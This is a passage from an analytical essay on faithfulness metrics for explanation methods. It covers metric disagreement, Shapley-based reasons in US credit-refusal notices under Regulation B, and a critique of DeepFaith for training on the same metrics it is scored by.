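With real networks, it is harder to tell whether two tests disagree because of measurement error or because they measure different things. Tomsett and colleagues found that changing the replacement colour from the average to random values changed which explanation method ranked first. If both colours are meant to simulate a missing pixel, at least one does so badly, and the disagreement is measurement error. If the user wants to know how the network responds to random colours in particular, the two tests measure different things. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement value can cause either kind of disagreement. The large effects of off-distribution inputs, described earlier,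 suggest that much of the disagreement in published results is measurement error.

Shanklin and colleagues' case against rival concepts of faithfulness is weaker. They point out that all eight metrics judge an explanation by the model's scores at the original and altered inputs, and infer that the metrics share a standard of accuracy. But their framework admits only such metrics, leaving out tests that change the model, such as ROAR and the randomisation tests, and tests of internal steps, such as interchange interventions. The one-unit and two-unit OR networks have the same score on every input of 0s and 1s, so on those inputs none of the eight metrics could rank a correct account of one network's mechanism above a correct account of the other's. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the mechanism seems to have a different concept of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues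 limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales that explain a model's predictions, and within those limits it is convincing.

### Choosing by use

If metrics test different claims, a user should first decide which claim matters. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The applicant needs a list of features without false positives, because changing a listed one should change the decision. The scientist can discard false positives using other knowledge, but a false negative could hide a discovery.

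Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can't protect the applicant, because a rationale that lists every feature gets perfect scores on both. On the OR network, changing each listed feature separately would show that x3 has no effect, but at (1, 1, 1) it would also make x1 and x2 appear to have none. A test that protects the applicant would have to include changing features in combination.

Sometimes the setting rules a metric out. *PowerGraph* (2024), a benchmark for models that predict cascading failures in power grids, uses a version of comprehensiveness but omits sufficiency. The expected explanation is the set of lines that tripped, and a few isolated lines don't form a power grid, so the model's score for them would mean little. *PowerGraph* also argues that tripped lines should be necessary but not sufficient for the outcome. This second reason is weaker because it concerns how grids fail,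 and the model may have learned something else.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues examine credit refusals in the United States in detail. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its "principal reasons", a duty that dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and is implemented by Regulation B. As Shanklin and colleagues quote the official interpretation of Regulation B, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or use any particular method to choose the reasons.

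The notices are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, and to tell applicants where they fell short so that they can improve or correct an error. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 that the duty to explain applies in full when lenders use complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues report that the duty remains, even after a 2026 revision of Regulation B.

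Nair and colleagues (2022), researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. It works as follows:

1. Group related features into factors that a notice can name, such as credit history.
2. Choose an approved applicant as the reference.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference between the two applicants' log-odds of default among the factors.
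4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite this procedure as a metric, a variant of faithfulness correlation, to expose the choices that need justification. The tester replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values and correlates the fall in the log-odds with the share of the named reasons that were in the group. With the right weights on the groups, the metric ranks notices of equal length exactly as their average Shapley value does. The procedure therefore gets the best possible score on this metric by construction, so its score is not evidence that its reasons are right.

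The reference applicant is one of these choices. Suppose the log-odds rise by 0.1 for each percentage point of income spent on debt payments and by 0.5 for each missed payment. The applicant spends 36% of income on debt payments and has missed three payments.

| Reference | Debt share | Missed payments | Contribution of debt | Contribution of missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline approved applicant | 35% | 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
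| Strong approved applicant | 15% | 0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

With the strong reference, a notice that gives one reason names debt, although the applicant is almost level with people who were approved. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the approval threshold, because the notice should show where the applicant fell short. The procedure allows such a reference, but Nair and colleagues illustrate it with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

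The official interpretation only partly supports this argument. It gives two example methods: the one that Shanklin and colleagues rely on compares the applicant with people at or just above the passing score, and the other compares the applicant with all applicants. The purpose of helping people to qualify supports the argument more strongly.

The other choice is how to treat factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's available credit) raise the log-odds by 4, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

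| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose log-odds exceed the reference by more than 6. This applicant's exceed it by 9.5, and correcting the utilisation figure alone would reduce that to 5.5, so the lender would approve the application. Because the notice omits utilisation, the applicant has no reason to check whether the figure is a clerical error.

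Ranking factors by the last column would fix this case but fail in another. If the penalty of 4 applied when either factor was bad, as in the OR network, correcting only one of them would change nothing, so both would get 0 even if the penalty was the whole reason for the refusal. Shapley values would still give each of them 2.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting supports a reference near the threshold but doesn't settle how to treat interactions. They leave the assessment and aggregation rules for future work. As with the OR network, a list of separate factors can't express "these two together" or "either of these", so any ranking of single factors will mislead some applicants.

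### When the metric becomes the target

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), by contrast, put ten metrics into a common form in *DeepFaith* and look for explanations that do well on all of them.

Their theory concerns an ideal attribution method, one whose attribution sums for any collection of feature sets correlate as strongly as possible with the effects of removing those sets. They argue that such a method, if it exists, is optimal on four of the metrics, and that the ranking it produces is optimal on the other six.

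No such method exists for the OR network. At (1, 1, 1), removing nothing, x1 alone, and x1 and x2 together lowers the score by 0, 0 and 1 respectively, so a perfect correlation requires x1 to get 0 and x2 to get a positive number. Replacing the removal of x1 alone with the removal of x2 alone requires x2 to get 0. No attribution satisfies both requirements, although each collection of removals allows a perfect correlation by itself. The condition does hold for an additive model such as (x1 + x2)/2, but the different removals don't conflict there anyway.

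Guo and colleagues also make the metrics more alike. Infidelity originally measured whether the predicted changes had the right size, but their version is a correlation, so doubling every attribution does not change it. Shanklin and colleagues, by contrast, require a rewritten metric to keep its original rankings. The theory also assumes one measure of correlation and one measure of effect throughout, while the experiments use different ones for different metrics.

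In practice, Guo and colleagues train a second network to produce the explanations:

1. Generate attributions with up to 14 existing methods and remove near-duplicates.
2. Discard any attribution that falls below a threshold on any of the ten metrics.
3. Train the explainer to imitate those that remain, then gradually shift to maximising the correlation from the theory.

In tests on 12 combinations of dataset and model, covering images, text and tables, the explainer had the best average rank across the ten metrics every time, including two ties. It took about 3 milliseconds to explain an ImageNet photograph, compared with 95 for Integrated Gradients.

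The average rank hides how much the metrics disagreed. On retinal scans with the image classifier DeiT, seven different methods came first on at least one of the ten metrics. Kernel SHAP was first on four and DeepFaith on only one. Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, came first of 15 methods on one correlation metric and last on another. DeepFaith won overall because it rarely did badly, which is useful, but the theory describes a method that is optimal on every metric at once. The detailed results for two of the image tasks are identical to the last digit, so at least one of those tables appears to be a mistake.

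The experiments also suggest that much of the explainer's performance came from imitation. On the retinal scans, an explainer trained only on the theoretical objective did worse on nine of the ten metrics than one trained only to imitate. Guo and colleagues attribute this to difficulties early in training.

A high score usually counts as evidence of faithfulness because the method wasn't designed around the test. DeepFaith, however, used the same ten metrics to select its training examples and to evaluate the result, and its final training objective is the correlation that four of them are based on. Good scores on new inputs show that the explainer learned to satisfy the metrics, but not whether it did so by finding the features the model uses or by exploiting weaknesses in the metrics, such as pixels whose replacement confuses the model. Even an edge detector, with no training, won one of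 Tomsett and colleagues' tests. There is no evidence that DeepFaith exploits such weaknesses, but its scores couldn't rule it out.

Optimising a metric is harmless when it measures exactly what the user wants to know. If an engineer asks what happens when each feature of the OR network is set to 0 separately, (0, 0, 0) minimises the corresponding infidelity because it is the correct answer. Optimising becomes a problem when the metric is only a proxy, as most of the ten metrics are, because users want to know about missing evidence and the metrics measure responses to grey patches or blurred pixels. Checks that were not used to train the explainer would then be more informative, for example whether it finds a planted feature or gives different maps for two classes in one picture.

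DeepFaith also needs a different kind of check because its trained explainer receives only the input. If a hospital updates its classifier but keeps the old explainer, the map for any given input stays the same. The model affects the maps only through the explainer's training, so a randomisation test would have to retrain the explainer for each altered model.
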